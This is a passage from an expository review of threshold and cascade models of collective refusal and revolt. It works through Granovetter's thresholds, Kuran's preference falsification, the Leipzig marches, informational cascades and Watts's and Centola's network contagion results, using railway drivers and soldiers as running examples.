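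The outcome is easier to predict in a larger population, unless the seed is exactly at the tipping point. The range of seeds that leaves the outcome in doubt shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so in a large population a seed slightly above one ninth is almost sure to succeed. An organiser has much worse odds in a small group. One committed refuser in a committee of nine is also a seed of one ninth, but the exact formula gives a 76 per cent chance that nobody follows him and only about a 6 per cent chance that the whole committee refuses. With the seed kept at one ninth, the chance of the refusal spreading through the group rises very slowly towards one half as groups grow, and it was still noticeably below one half in simulated groups of ten million.

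### Rare refusals in cautious populations

Some populations are so cautious that one instigator will almost never get anyone else to join. Suppose F(x) = x², so that only 1 per cent of people would join a refusal that had reached 10 per cent of the group, and half would hold out until it passed 71 per cent. An unusual sample from this population could still end up with everyone refusing. In *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, Fontanari (2026) calculated how unlikely such samples are and what their thresholds look like.

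The chance that a cascade stops near a share x of the group falls exponentially with the group's size. Leaving out factors that change more slowly, it is

P ≈ e^(−N × I(x)),

where I(x) depends on how far the group's thresholds must depart from the population's. In the cautious population, I is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, for full refusal. Adding ten people to the group therefore makes full refusal more than twenty times less likely.

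This paper also corrected a mistake in Fontanari's June paper, which for large groups had replaced Q(k) with [F(k/N)]^k, the chance that all k refusers have thresholds of k or lower. That condition is necessary for a cascade but often not sufficient, because somebody must also be ready to join at every stage. For full refusal the shortcut gives a chance of 1, since nobody's threshold is above 100 per cent. Fontanari revised the calculation after another researcher, Zeraoulia, published a comment on it. The formulas for evenly spread thresholds did not depend on the shortcut and still hold.

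Zeraoulia also corrected an estimate for populations in which each early refuser brings in half a person on average. The June simulations had given an average group size of about 1.2 refusers, including the lone instigator. The correct average for a large population is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or 2, and it does not increase with population size.

Fontanari found that the pattern of thresholds among people who take part in a rare large cascade depends on the population. If low thresholds are the most common, the participants resemble an ordinary sample of people with thresholds below the final level. If high thresholds are the most common, as in the cautious population, the participants' thresholds are spread evenly from zero to the final level, with just enough people ready at each stage. In a humped population, the participants' thresholds are spread evenly at the low end and follow the population's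 own shape further up, provided the cascade is large enough. In a population with clusters at both extremes, they follow the population's shape at the low end and are spread evenly further up. Someone who surveyed a cautious unit after a surprising refusal might therefore find a steady gradation of thresholds and wrongly assume that other units had the same.

### How unreliable people can make a group more predictable

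So far, everyone has followed their threshold exactly, but real people miscount, lose their nerve or lose their temper. In simulations, Macy and Evtushenko found that such deviations can, surprisingly, make a group's behaviour easier to predict.

They drew groups of 100 from a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.2, which is Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. The standard deviation of the final level was 42 percentage points. Macy and Evtushenko then gave each person a probability of taking part in each round,

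p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both in per cent. People whose threshold has just been reached take part half the time. Those who are ten points short do so 12 per cent of the time, and those thirty points short almost never do. People can also withdraw. With this rule, groups converged on full participation, and the differences between them had almost disappeared within 25 rounds.

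Noise can restart a stalled cascade, as the ten soldiers from the first section show. Their refusals stopped at five because the next two men needed to see six. Under the noisy rule, each of those two would have a 12 per cent chance of refusing in any round with five refusals, which gives a 22 per cent chance that at least one would. Their thresholds don't change, but they get a new chance to refuse in every round. Noise can also make people withdraw their refusals, but it has much less effect once everyone is refusing. A person with a threshold of 25 per cent is then 75 points past it and will hardly ever withdraw.

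The noise also effectively widens the spread of thresholds. Someone who follows this rule behaves like a person whose threshold fluctuates from round to round with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Combined with the differences between people, this gives a total spread of about 15 points, which is well above the critical value of 12.2 and about the same as among the railway drivers in the previous section, who all refused within a week. So the noise both smoothed out luck in the sampling and moved the groups away from the tipping point, into the range where a large group would be expected to refuse in full.

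Noise can make outcomes less predictable in populations with too few instigators. Macy and Evtushenko found that cascades reliably failed in such populations as long as people followed their thresholds exactly. With noise, somebody occasionally acted before enough others had to meet their threshold, and this set off a large cascade. They call this spontaneous instigation and suggest it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

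Noise did much less to make outcomes predictable in small groups. With ten people, the standard deviation of the final level was 27 points without noise and 21 points after 100 rounds with it. Small groups have wider gaps between their members' thresholds and fewer people who might cross those gaps by accident. Groups of 1,000, by contrast, reached full participation within about ten rounds.

The number of rounds also matters. A workforce that decides every morning whether to work has many chances to cross a gap in thresholds, while a platoon that receives one order may have only one or two. If refusals are permanent, as resignations usually are, noise can only add to them, and given unlimited time everyone would eventually refuse. Macy and Evtushenko ruled this out by letting people stop refusing.

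They advise organisers of small groups to make sure the instigators turn up, and organisers of large groups to build enthusiasm and be patient. They also suggest that an unexpected failure of collective action is more likely to be due to who happened to be in the group, and an unexpected success to somebody acting out of character. Both suggestions rest on simulations. Testing them on real refusals would require knowing who was present and what each person had been expected to do.

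## Why other people's refusals matter: safety, information and hidden opinion

Granovetter took thresholds as given and worked out their consequences. Later writers tried to explain why one person's refusal makes another's more likely. Refusing may become safer as numbers grow. People who already object may stop hiding it once others speak up. Or people may learn from others' refusals, such as how many are unhappy or whether a borrower is about to fail. Any of these could give someone a threshold of 20 per cent, but they lead to different predictions about what would stop a refusal from spreading.

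### Safety in numbers

Suppose a railway can afford to discipline only 20 drivers for refusing a new roster, and picks them at random from those who refuse. The punishment costs a driver £3,000. A driver who joins n others is certain to be among those punished if that makes 20 refusers or fewer. Beyond that point his chance of punishment is 20/(n + 1), so his expected penalty is

£3,000 × 20/(n + 1).

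A driver who would pay £300 to escape the roster refuses once the expected penalty falls to £300. This happens when he would be the 200th refuser, so his threshold is 199. A driver who would pay £600 has a threshold of 99. If the railway doubles the penalty, these thresholds rise to 399 and 199. The earlier railway example assumed that a fine raises everyone's threshold equally, but here it raises the threshold more for drivers who mind the roster less.

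Drivers who would pay £3,000 or more to refuse will do so even if nobody else does. The railway can punish up to 20 refusers, so the second or tenth gains no protection from the others, and nobody has a threshold between 1 and 19. A cascade can't begin unless at least 20 drivers refuse knowing they will be punished. An employer who can punish only a small part of a workforce may therefore still deter all of it.

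Thresholds also depend on whom the railway punishes. If it disciplined only the first 20 drivers who refused, anyone who refused after them would be safe. Every driver who disliked the roster, but not enough to accept punishment, would then have a threshold of exactly 20, however strong the dislike.

Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, calls the assumption of safety in numbers weak. He argues that a government can ignore a small protest but not a large one, and that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. If he is right, the expected penalty may rise before it falls as more people refuse. A train driver might refuse alongside ten colleagues whom the railway ignores, go back to work when fifty refuse and the railway starts punishing them, and refuse again when three hundred do. This would violate Granovetter's condition that each person's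 net benefit from refusing changes sign only once.

Slee suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more. People with this motive would also have thresholds, but a harsher penalty might not raise them much.

### Hidden opinion

People also go along with things they dislike because they would lose friends, promotion or their good name if they dissented openly. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolution on this in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from the one held privately.

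In his model, a person's private preference x lies between 0, for complete agreement with the government, and 1, for complete agreement with the opposition. In public, everyone sides with one or the other. Each choice brings reputational utility, which grows with the share of people on that side, and integrity utility, which grows the closer that side is to the person's private preference. People ignore the effect of their own choice on who governs, because one person's influence is negligible.

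Kuran left the exact functions open. For a simple case, suppose that reputation is worth 5 points times the share of people on one's own side, and integrity 5 points times the closeness of public choice to private view. If a share S of the population publicly supports the opposition, a person's utility is

5(1 − S) + 5(1 − x) for supporting the government, and

5S + 5x for supporting the opposition.

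The two payoffs are equal when S = 1 − x, so 1 − x is the person's threshold. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 strongly favours the opposition. But when only 10 per cent of people openly oppose the government, he gets 5.5 points for supporting it and 4.5 for opposing it, so he supports it in public. He changes sides when open opposition reaches 20 per cent.

If people cared only about reputation, everyone in this example would switch at 50 per cent. Kuran contrasts his theory with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, which leaves out integrity. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978–79, and that some stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall.

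Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (1991), is well known for an example with ten people. A version of it can start from the private preferences 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. In per cent, the thresholds are then

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

One person opposes the government, and the opposition stays at 10 per cent because nobody else will join until it reaches 20. Now suppose an official humiliates the second person, whose private preference moves from 0.8 to 0.9. The thresholds become

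0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The second person joins, which brings in the third, and so on until 90 per cent are in open opposition, although the average private preference has risen only from 0.53 to 0.54. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, open opposition after the same incident would have stopped at 20 per cent.

The arithmetic matches that of Granovetter's crowd of a hundred, but Kuran's model also accounts for what people can see. Before the incident, nine of the ten publicly support the government, though four of those nine privately prefer the opposition. Afterwards, nine publicly oppose it, though three of those nine privately prefer the old government. Kuran uses these three to explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who marched for them. The new leaders have just seen how fast public support can vanish, and they suspect that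 many of their own supporters are pretending.

### Surprising beforehand, obvious afterwards

Kuran defined a society's revolutionary potential to measure how much its apparent calm might hide. In a society with two stable levels of opposition, it is the possible jump between them minus the rise in expected opposition needed to trigger that jump, all divided by the largest jump that could ever occur. In two of his examples, everyone publicly supports the government. One has a tipping point at 50 per cent opposition and an upper equilibrium at 80, which gives a potential of 0.3. The other has a tipping point at 20 per cent and an upper equilibrium at 100, which gives 0.8.

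The people with the most at stake have badly misjudged how close a revolution was. According to Kuran, a CIA study in September 1977 described Iran as an island of stability, sixteen months before the Shah left. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

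A revolution exposes the discontent that people had been hiding, and historians then find plenty of causes. Kuran blames two mental shortcuts. People give most weight to the information that comes most easily to mind, and they expect great events to have great causes. Some writers attribute the Iranian revolution to disappointment when oil revenues fell after 1975. Kuran replies that some Iranians had felt deprived throughout the 1960s and 1970s, and that Turkey, Brazil and India also suffered economic shocks in the 1970s without revolutions. Participants make the problem worse by exaggerating how early they turned against the old government.

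Kuran also argued that growing discontent cannot start a revolution by itself, but this assumes that even the most discontented person would not oppose the government alone. In the ten-person example, which has an instigator, one person's extra discontent is enough to start a revolution. Historical evidence does at least suggest that discontent is a poor predictor of unrest. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

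A government can bring about its own fall by easing repression, since this makes open opposition less risky and so lowers people's thresholds. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians to have open trials before military tribunals, partly to forestall pressure from the American president Jimmy Carter. These measures were popular, which fits poorly with theories that trace revolutions to unpopular policies.

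Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which most people privately reject something but believe that most others accept it. *Now out of Never* traces the idea to Floyd Allport in 1924 and the term to Richard Schanck in 1932. Preference falsification can produce this mistaken belief, and governments have sometimes helped to preserve it. Communist Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends".

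Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think may not be enough. Suppose the railway drivers hold a secret ballot and learn that 80 per cent hate the new roster. If they had kept quiet for fear of disagreeing with colleagues, many may now refuse. If they had kept quiet for fear of the railway, each still needs others to refuse too, and the ballot hasn't shown how many will. In that case, it helps only if it makes drivers expect more refusals.

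### What the Leipzig marches revealed

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt that the authorities put down by force. There were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) that people marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

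Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), interprets 42 such demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a way for the public to discover what the regime was like. East Germans knew how the state had treated them personally but not how it had treated everyone else. They learned from a large turnout that their bad experiences were common.

On this account, the effect of turnout depends on what people expected. A march of 20,000 is encouraging if onlookers expected 5,000 and discouraging if they expected 50,000, so a movement can collapse even after a huge turnout. Who marches also matters. A known radical would march against almost any government, so onlookers learn little about this one from his presence. Suppose a moderate has a 20 per cent chance of marching if the government is very bad and a 5 per cent chance if it is tolerable. Seeing her march quadruples the odds that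 the government is very bad. Simple threshold models omit this difference between marchers because they count every refuser equally.

The later marches offer some evidence for the theory. Lohmann found that they slowly died out as they stopped revealing anything new. If only fear for their safety had held people back, marching should have remained easy once hundreds of thousands were doing it. But people may also have stopped because they had got what they wanted, and we can't tell from turnout figures whether they stopped for that reason or because they had nothing left to learn.

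The theory should work less well where people already know what others think. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) makes this point about Iran, which had some reformist newspapers and a less restricted civil society than East Germany. Iranians therefore probably already had some idea of public opinion, so they would learn less from a mass protest.

### Copying people who may know better

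Economists usually use the term "informational cascade" in a narrower sense. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee showed how people who decide in turn can rationally ignore their own information and copy those before them. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed the same in a separate paper that year. In these models, other people's choices matter only as evidence, because nobody gains safety or approval from acting as others do.

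Suppose several banks decide in turn whether to refuse a loan to a firm that is equally likely to be sound or failing. Each bank's own analysis is right 70 per cent of the time. Banks can see earlier decisions but not the analyses behind them, and a bank whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own analysis. The first two banks refuse, so both of their analyses must have pointed to failure. The third bank's analysis says the firm is sound. For this bank, the odds that the firm is failing are

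(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 2.33,

which is a probability of 70 per cent. The third bank refuses despite its own analysis. Since it would have refused whatever its analysis said, its decision tells the fourth bank nothing, and the fourth bank is in the same position. Every later bank refuses too. If the firm is actually sound, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two banks both get it wrong. Allowing for the cases in which early banks disagree and the run starts later, the chance that a long line of banks ends up wrongly refusing is about 16 per cent.

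A thousand refusals in this run contain no more information than the first two, so a little public news can end the run. Suppose an auditor who is right 80 per cent of the time announces that the firm is sound. For the next bank whose own analysis agrees, the odds of failure fall from 2.33 to 2.33 × (0.2/0.8), or 0.58, so it lends. Any auditor even slightly more reliable than a single bank would have the same effect. The news might make no difference if each bank were refusing because the firm could not survive without the other banks' loans, since a bank could then be sure the firm was well run and still refuse.

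Copying can also produce a unanimous revolt. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, describes a model by Christopher Ellis and John Fender in which a revolution succeeds only if every poor citizen joins it. They decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions. At first, anyone whose private information is unfavourable to revolt will stay out and stop it. After enough people have rebelled in a row, even someone with unfavourable information joins. The early decisions therefore determine the outcome, since later ones add to the number of rebels without revealing any new information.

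### Did thresholds bring down the communist governments?

Many accounts of 1989 put more weight on organisation. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* stresses that the crowds at the Wall came after months of growing demonstrations. In Leipzig, a small congregation had met to pray for peace every Monday since the early 1980s, and civil rights activists revived the street protests in late summer 1989. Kopstein, in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, criticises rational-choice accounts, among others, for assuming that intellectuals mobilised everyone else.

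Romania is a useful comparison because its opposition had little organisation. Richard Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, cites a June 1989 count of two independent organisations inside Romania and thirteen in Bulgaria. That spring, six former senior communists published a letter criticising the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and several intellectuals also spoke out, but hardly anyone followed. Mass protest began in December in Timișoara, after the authorities tried to evict a Hungarian pastor. The city was about 50 miles from the Yugoslav and Hungarian borders, within reach of foreign broadcasts about the revolutions elsewhere.

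Hall found strong evidence that people acted partly on what they expected others to do, and equally strong evidence that the type of regime, existing organisation, the government's response to protest and the loyalty of the army mattered. The failure of the six communists' letter is hard to explain by counting refusers. Hall argues that it failed because the regime had estranged the party elite from the rest of society, and because the signatories blamed Ceaușescu and his circle without admitting their own responsibility. An information model can allow for this, since onlookers may learn little from the complaints of people they distrust.

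Defenders of threshold models can reply that organisers work by changing thresholds or beliefs about them. Kuran gives leaders three tasks: exposing hidden discontent, changing private opinions and making it more rewarding to join. Khomeini's strikes and demonstrations were meant to convince people that the Shah was finished. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to make people think antigovernment feeling is more common than they had believed. Outside events can also change thresholds or beliefs. When the Soviet Union declined to intervene in Poland in August 1989, people in several countries at once came to see protest as less risky.

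This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. A Soviet decision that lowered everyone's threshold would be a shared cause, and a historian explaining 1989 may care more about that decision than about the cascade that followed. Organisation explains the first 1,200 people in Leipzig better than it explains the 300,000 who marched nine weeks later. The growth in between looks like people responding to earlier marches, but it could also reflect weekly news that the government was weakening. It is impossible to tell from the turnout figures alone which mattered more.

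Marchers' own accounts have not settled the question either. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". One marcher, whom Gareth Dale quotes in *Who were 'the people'?*, remembered walking into the crowd alone: "I saw police but felt no fear." His memory is consistent with safety in numbers, relief at saying what he thought, and pride in belonging.

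### Is a threshold just a description of what someone did?

If the only evidence that a soldier had a threshold of four is that he refused after four others had, the threshold doesn't explain why he refused. Slee makes a similar objection to explanations based on hidden opinion. He argues that before an uprising nobody can tell whether citizens are content or falsifying their preferences, so people always identify hidden opinion afterwards. He quotes the political theorist Xavier Marquez, who doubts that it makes sense to look for a "genuine" level of support for Libya's Muammar Gaddafi apart from the threats, rewards and beliefs that made people obey him. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), which extends Kuran's model to several countries, acknowledges that models based on preferences and identity are hard to check against real data.

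Kuran accepted that the data were scarce but replied that nobody collects data until a theory gives them a reason to. He pointed to work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, on detecting gaps between private and public opinion. *Now out of Never* also cites some evidence from before 1989, in a 1983 article on surveys of how people in five communist countries would have voted if they could. Slee is therefore wrong that hidden opposition can be detected only after the event.

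Thresholds also stop being circular when researchers estimate them from one period and use them to predict another, as Alipour and colleagues did with Twitter activity. Private opinion alone would not be enough to estimate thresholds for refusal. In the simple version of Kuran's model above, a person with a private preference of 0.8 has a threshold of 20 per cent. If the reputational reward for siding with the government rose by 2 points, their threshold would rise to 40 per cent, although they would give the same opinion in an anonymous survey.

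## Who sees whom: cascades on networks

In the models so far, everyone in a group sees everyone else and gives each person equal weight. Real soldiers and drivers see only some of their colleagues, and they care more about what their friends do. Granovetter allowed for friendship by counting friends twice. In his example, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them are rioting. Counting friends twice, he gets 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 rioters and 5 × 2 + 47 = 57 others. Rioters are then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins.

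Friendship can also stop a riot. Granovetter simulated many patterns of friendship in his crowd with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. Almost any pattern prevented the full riot, and the most common result was a single rioter. Suppose everyone has 20 friends and counts each friend as two people, so that the crowd of 100 counts as 120. The person with a threshold of 1 per cent sees the instigator as 1 in 120 if they are strangers, which is too few for him to join, and as 2 in 120 if they are friends, which is enough. He is friends with only a fifth of the crowd, so about four times in five the instigator riots alone.

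In the crowd with nobody at a threshold of 1, friendships rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. They had the most effect when people knew about a quarter of the crowd, which Granovetter could not explain. Part of the reason may be that each extra friend makes a person more likely to know the instigator but reduces the influence of any one friend. Suppose friends count three times as much as strangers. Someone with a threshold of 2 per cent will then follow an instigator he knows only if he has 25 friends or fewer, because with more friends one rioter looks like less than 2 per cent of the crowd.

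Distance also affects who sees whom. Granovetter cites a study of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles, which found more than 1,850 separate acts over five days and a wide area, so nobody could have seen them all. He suggests that a little movement between scattered groups might spread a riot further than a lot of movement would, because if too many people leave a group in which most are rioting, those who remain may stop.

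### When one refusing contact is enough

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) modelled people who respond only to their own contacts. Each person acts once the share of their contacts who are acting reaches their threshold. Suppose that every driver on a very large railway has a threshold of 18 per cent and is linked at random to a few colleagues. A driver with five contacts will refuse if one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A driver with six contacts needs to see two refusals, because one in six is less than 17 per cent.

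When one driver starts to refuse, hardly anyone will have two refusing contacts, because a driver's contacts in a large random network rarely know each other. At first, then, refusal can spread only through drivers who will refuse once a single contact does. Watts calls such people vulnerable. He argued that a large cascade is possible only if enough of them are connected to form a cluster that makes up a sizeable share of the network.

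To find out when such a cluster exists, let p(k) be the share of drivers with k contacts and z the average number of contacts. Let ρ(k) be the share of drivers with k contacts whom one refusal can move. Drivers with many contacts are more likely to know any given refuser, so the chance that a refuser's contact has k contacts himself is k × p(k)/z. If one refusal moves him, his k − 1 other contacts will then see a refusal. The number of drivers who see a refusal therefore keeps growing if each of them leads, on average, to more than one other driver seeing one:

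Σ k(k − 1) × ρ(k) × p(k) / z > 1.

Watts derived the same condition by calculating when the average size of a vulnerable cluster becomes infinite.

If every pair of drivers is equally likely to know each other, the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution. With a threshold of 18 per cent, ρ(k) is 1 for drivers with up to five contacts and 0 for everyone else. The condition then simplifies to

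z × P(3 or fewer) > 1,

where P(3 or fewer) is the chance that a Poisson variable with average z is at most three. The table applies this to railways whose drivers have different numbers of contacts.

| Average number of contacts | Chance that one refusal can move a refuser's contact | Further drivers who see a refusal, for each who does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 82% | 1.94 |
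| 5 | 44% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 29% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.34 |

Large cascades are possible when drivers have between about 1.02 and 5.8 contacts on average. Below that range, nearly every driver is easily swayed, but the network is split into small, separate pieces, and refusal cannot spread between them. Above it, everyone is connected, but most drivers have so many obedient contacts that one refusal does not sway them. Watts's simulations of 10,000 people roughly matched the predicted range. In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney found a similar upper limit in experiments on finite networks.

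Within the range, a large cascade starts only if the first refuser belongs to the vulnerable cluster or knows somebody in it. Once the whole cluster has refused, drivers with six or ten contacts may see two or three refusals and refuse too. In Watts's simulations, the cascade then spread to nearly everyone connected to the network, even when the vulnerable cluster was small.

Near the lower end of the range, cascades come in all sizes, and those of at least 100 people are about a third as common as those of at least 10. Near the upper end, almost every cascade dies out at once, but the rare exception reaches nearly everyone. In one set of 1,000 trials, on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts each, Watts saw a single large cascade. An employer who had watched hundreds of isolated refusals come to nothing in such a workforce could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that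 it was safe from mass refusal.

Well-connected people are more likely to start a large cascade. If a share S of the network belongs to the vulnerable cluster, a refuser with k contacts has a chance of

1 − (1 − S)^k

of knowing at least one of its members. When S is 2 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for someone with five contacts and 45 per cent for someone with thirty. An organiser gains little from looking for such people in a dense random network, because hardly anyone there has many more contacts than average.

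Watts also found that cascades are possible on more networks when thresholds vary more, but on fewer when the number of contacts varies more. People who join a refusal easily because they have low thresholds may have many contacts to pass it on to, while those who join easily because they have few contacts can pass it on to only a few people.

The upper limit on contacts applies only if each driver's threshold is a share of his colleagues. If he needed to see a fixed number of refusals however many colleagues he had, more contacts could only help refusal spread. A share makes sense if colleagues who keep working put pressure on him to do the same. A fixed number makes more sense if he ignores them and only wants, say, two people he trusts to refuse first. An employer deciding whether to bring isolated drivers together would need to know which kind of threshold fits them better.

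### Groups that keep refusal out

In a large random network, a person's contacts seldom know one another, but the members of a real crew usually do. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) showed how close-knit groups can stop a behaviour from spreading. He called a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of his contacts inside it. Suppose people refuse once a share q of their contacts do. If every member of an obedient group has more than 1 − q of his contacts inside it, he has less than q outside, so nobody in the group will refuse even if everyone outside it does.

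In a finite group, only a cohesive subgroup, in which each member has more than a share 1 − q of his contacts inside the subgroup, can stop a cascade. Each person still obeying when the cascade ends must have less than the threshold share q of his contacts refusing, and so more than 1 − q obeying. The people who never refused therefore form such a subgroup.

Suppose there are two crews of four drivers. Each driver knows the other three in his crew and one driver in the other crew. Everyone refuses once 30 per cent of his contacts do, which means two of the four. If two drivers in the first crew start to refuse, the other two each see two refusals and join them. Each driver in the second crew now sees one refusal in four, or 25 per cent, so the cascade stops at four drivers.

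One new friendship between the crews would restart the cascade. If a driver in the second crew befriends one in the first, two of his five contacts are refusing, so he refuses. Each of his three crewmates then sees two refusals among four contacts and joins. A quarrel between two drivers in the second crew would have the same effect, even if the employer provoked it to prevent refusal. Each of the two would have three contacts left, one of whom is refusing. That is 33 per cent, so both refuse and the other two follow.

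Morris also proved that a behaviour cannot spread from a small group through an unlimited population if everyone needs more than half of their contacts to adopt it first. The proof works by counting the ties between refusers and non-refusers. Suppose someone with five contacts joins after three of them have refused. Three ties drop out of the count, because both people are now refusing, and at most two are added. Each person who joins therefore lowers the count by at least one. Ten committed refusers with six contacts each have at most 60 ties to other people, so at most 60 people can ever join them, however large the workforce is.

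The limit is often lower than a half. Suppose soldiers stand in a very large square formation, and each watches the four men directly in front, behind, left and right. If one whole row refuses, a man in the next row sees one of his four neighbours refusing. Morris showed that refusal can spread from a small group through the whole formation only if thresholds are at or below a quarter. If the soldiers also watch the four men diagonally next to them, a man beside the refusing row sees three refusals in eight, and the limit rises to three eighths. In an endless chain of command where everyone has one superior and five subordinates, the limit is one sixth. Refusal can enter a branch from outside only through the person at its head, and only one of his six contacts, his superior, is outside the branch.

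Refusal can pass between neighbouring groups more easily when their contacts overlap. According to Morris, this is because a behaviour that starts out spreading quickly reaches people who have little contact with one another, and then stops.

### Why one distant friend may not be enough

Overlapping contacts are less useful to a job seeker because they tend to know about the same vacancies. Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances outside a person's own circle are especially useful for spreading news, and that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through them. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, replied that this holds only for simple contagions, which a single contact can pass on, such as a cold or a football score. In a complex contagion, a person acts only after at least two different people have acted, so hearing ten times about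 the same colleague's refusal is not enough.

They suggest four reasons why people may need more than one source. An action may be worthwhile only if enough others take part. An unlikely claim is easier to believe when several people confirm it. A contested action seems more legitimate when several friends have joined. Strong emotions can build up among people who gather. All four could apply to refusal, although the last would apply more to a crowd of strikers than to banks.

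Suppose drivers live around a large ring, and each knows the two nearest neighbours on each side. A driver refuses once two contacts have refused. If drivers 1 and 2 refuse, driver 3 sees them both and joins. Driver 4 sees drivers 2 and 3 and joins, and refusal continues round the ring. Now suppose driver 1 also knows driver 50. This link would start a second outbreak if one refusing contact were enough, but driver 50 needs two, so the link alone does not start one.

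Starting a second outbreak requires three long ties. Driver 50 needs two ties to refusers, and driver 51 needs one, since he will also see driver 50 refuse. Driver 52 then sees both of them refuse and needs no long tie. In general, if each person needs *a* refusing contacts, the bridge between two distant neighbourhoods must contain *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, which is six when they need three contacts and fifteen when they need five. Three ties placed at random on a large ring will almost never land in the right places.

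Swapping nearby friends for distant ones can even stop refusal from spreading locally. If driver 4 loses touch with driver 2, he sees only driver 3 refusing, and the cascade ends on that side of the ring. Rings with more overlap can lose some ties and still spread refusal. When everyone knows the five nearest people on each side, up to fifteen ties link neighbouring groups, and three would be enough. But Centola and Macy found that too much random rewiring stops any complex contagion, whereas a simple contagion spreads faster the more random the network is.

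*Complex contagions* (2022), a later review, notes that bridges made up of several ties usually consist of strong ties between people who live near each other, but that overlapping groups of friends on sites such as Facebook can form them over long distances. A union that wanted refusal to spread from one depot to another would therefore gain much more from introducing several drivers from each than from sending one delegate.

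This conclusion depends on people following their thresholds closely. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties do speed up spreading when people's decisions are partly random. Suppose 1,000 drivers live around the ring and refusal advances by one driver a day in each direction, so that it reaches everyone in about 500 days. Now add one tie to the far side, and suppose a driver with only one refusing contact has a 5 per cent chance of refusing each day and keeps refusing once he starts. The driver at the far end will refuse after 20 days on average, and one of his four neighbours about five days later. Together they start a second outbreak, which cuts the total time roughly in half. Long ties would help less if the lone refuser soon gave up, or if the order came only once.

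### An experiment with health buddies

Centola (2010) tested the theory on real people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. He recruited 1,528 participants from health websites to an online community he had built. Each had an anonymous profile, and the site matched them with "health buddies" who shared their interests. Some participants' buddies formed overlapping clusters, while others' were scattered at random through the network. Participants could learn about a new health forum only through messages from their contacts, according to The Journalist's Resource. Centola started by having one person in each network register for the forum, and whenever someone joined, the site notified that person's buddies.

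In Centola's experiment, 54 per cent of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones, and joining spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. Scientific American's *Behavior Influenced More In Denser Networks* reports these figures but calls the clustered networks denser. That is misleading, because Centola compared different arrangements of ties, and the random networks had shortcuts in place of overlapping ties.

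This is good evidence that clustering can help a behaviour to spread, since Centola controlled who heard from whom. Scattered ties slowed this behaviour but did not stop it, as the 38 per cent shows. Joining a health forum carries no risk of dismissal or a court-martial, so people probably need more reassurance before refusing an order. That would make clustering more important, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

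### Withstanding any small group of refusers

Watts and Morris calculated whether a small group could set off a very large cascade in networks where all ties were equally strong. A manager may want to know whether any three people could win over even one colleague in an organisation where some people have far more influence than others. Harris and Topaz (2026) provide a test for this in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*. They wanted to explain how harmful conduct, such as excessive force or fraudulent reporting, spreads among people who are not inclined to it.

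In their model, each member of an institution has a threshold for harmful conduct. The institution's rules and incentives already push him part of the way there, and the remaining gap is his net threshold. Each colleague who behaves harmfully adds an amount of pressure that varies by colleague. Once a member starts behaving harmfully, he never stops.

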